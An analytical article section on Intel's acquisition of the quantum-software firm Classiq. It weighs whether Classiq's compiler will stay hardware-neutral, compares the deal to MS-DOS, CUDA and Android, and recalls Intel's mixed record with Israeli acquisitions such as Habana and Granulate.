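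### Whether Classiq will stay neutral

Intel could favor its own machines while still supporting its rivals' by giving Classiq's engineers early access to its chips and having them tune the engine's circuits for spin qubits first. Other makers might also hesitate to share details of unreleased machines with an Intel subsidiary. Customers would have trouble noticing any of this, because their programs would still compile for rival machines, but with more gates than necessary.

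But Intel also has a strong commercial reason to keep the software neutral. Dozens of companies are building quantum computers from different kinds of qubits, and nobody knows which kind will win. Customers pay Classiq partly so that they don't have to choose yet. If its software worked well only on Intel's chips, many of them would leave, and Intel would have wasted much of what it paid. I expect this incentive to protect customers for the next few years, but less so once Intel has a competitive machine to sell.

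Intel has said that it will continue to support Classiq's existing integrations with other hardware after the deal closes. According to Bao's report, this includes hardware from Intel's competitors. ServerNews' *Intel Acquires Startup Classiq, Developer of Software for Quantum Computers* (2026), a Russian summary of the announcement, adds that development of software not tied to particular machines or qubit types will continue. These are clear statements of intent, but they include no end date or promise of equal optimization. Because the commitment is to "existing" integrations, it is also unclear how quickly Classiq would support a rival's next machine. C12 will be an interesting case because it develops spin qubits, as Intel does.

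People have compared the deal both to software that runs on many makers' hardware and to software built for one maker's. Minerbi said that Intel's chief technology officer, Pushkar Ranade, presents the purchase to analysts as the next step after MS-DOS and CUDA. Microsoft's MS-DOS ran on personal computers from many makers, whereas NVIDIA built CUDA for its own graphics processors, and CUDA helped keep customers using those processors. Globes compares the deal to Google's purchase of Android, which gave Google a place on other companies' phones and some control over their hardware.

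The planned organization is ambiguous in the same way. Mendezitsky reports that Classiq will be a separate business unit and keep almost its present structure. It has about 140 employees, twice as many as Intel's quantum group. Minerbi expects it to lead Intel's quantum work in software, hardware and business development. Being a separate unit should protect the software team from being absorbed, but leading the hardware work would make the people who are responsible for neutral software also responsible for the success of Intel's qubits. The founders' exact roles are still undecided.

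Intel's record suggests that neglect may be a bigger danger than favoritism. Globes writes that people close to Classiq know of criticism of the decision to sell to Intel, and that most of Intel's Israeli acquisitions have failed. It names Mobileye ($15.3 billion), Habana Labs ($2 billion) and Granulate ($650 million). Intel eventually shut Granulate down and laid off its staff.

Habana, which made AI chips, is the closest parallel, because Intel bought it to catch up in a new kind of computing. Sources in Ynetnews' *How Intel wrecked a $2B purchase of Israeli startup and fell behind* blame Habana's decline on Intel's fragmented AI strategy and failure to commit to one approach. But a large buyer can make such a deal work. NVIDIA completed its purchase of Mellanox, another Israeli company, at about the same time, and that business now brings in more than $13 billion a year.

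This time, Intel has reportedly set aside more than $100 million to keep Classiq's employees, and Tan has a personal stake in the outcome. These are reasons for some optimism, although a new chief executive or a few bad quarters could undo them.

A shutdown like Granulate's would be worse for Classiq's customers than a bias toward Intel's machines, because their Qmod models would no longer compile for any machine. Large customers could ask for a contract under which a third party holds a copy of the compiler and releases it to them if Intel ends the service.
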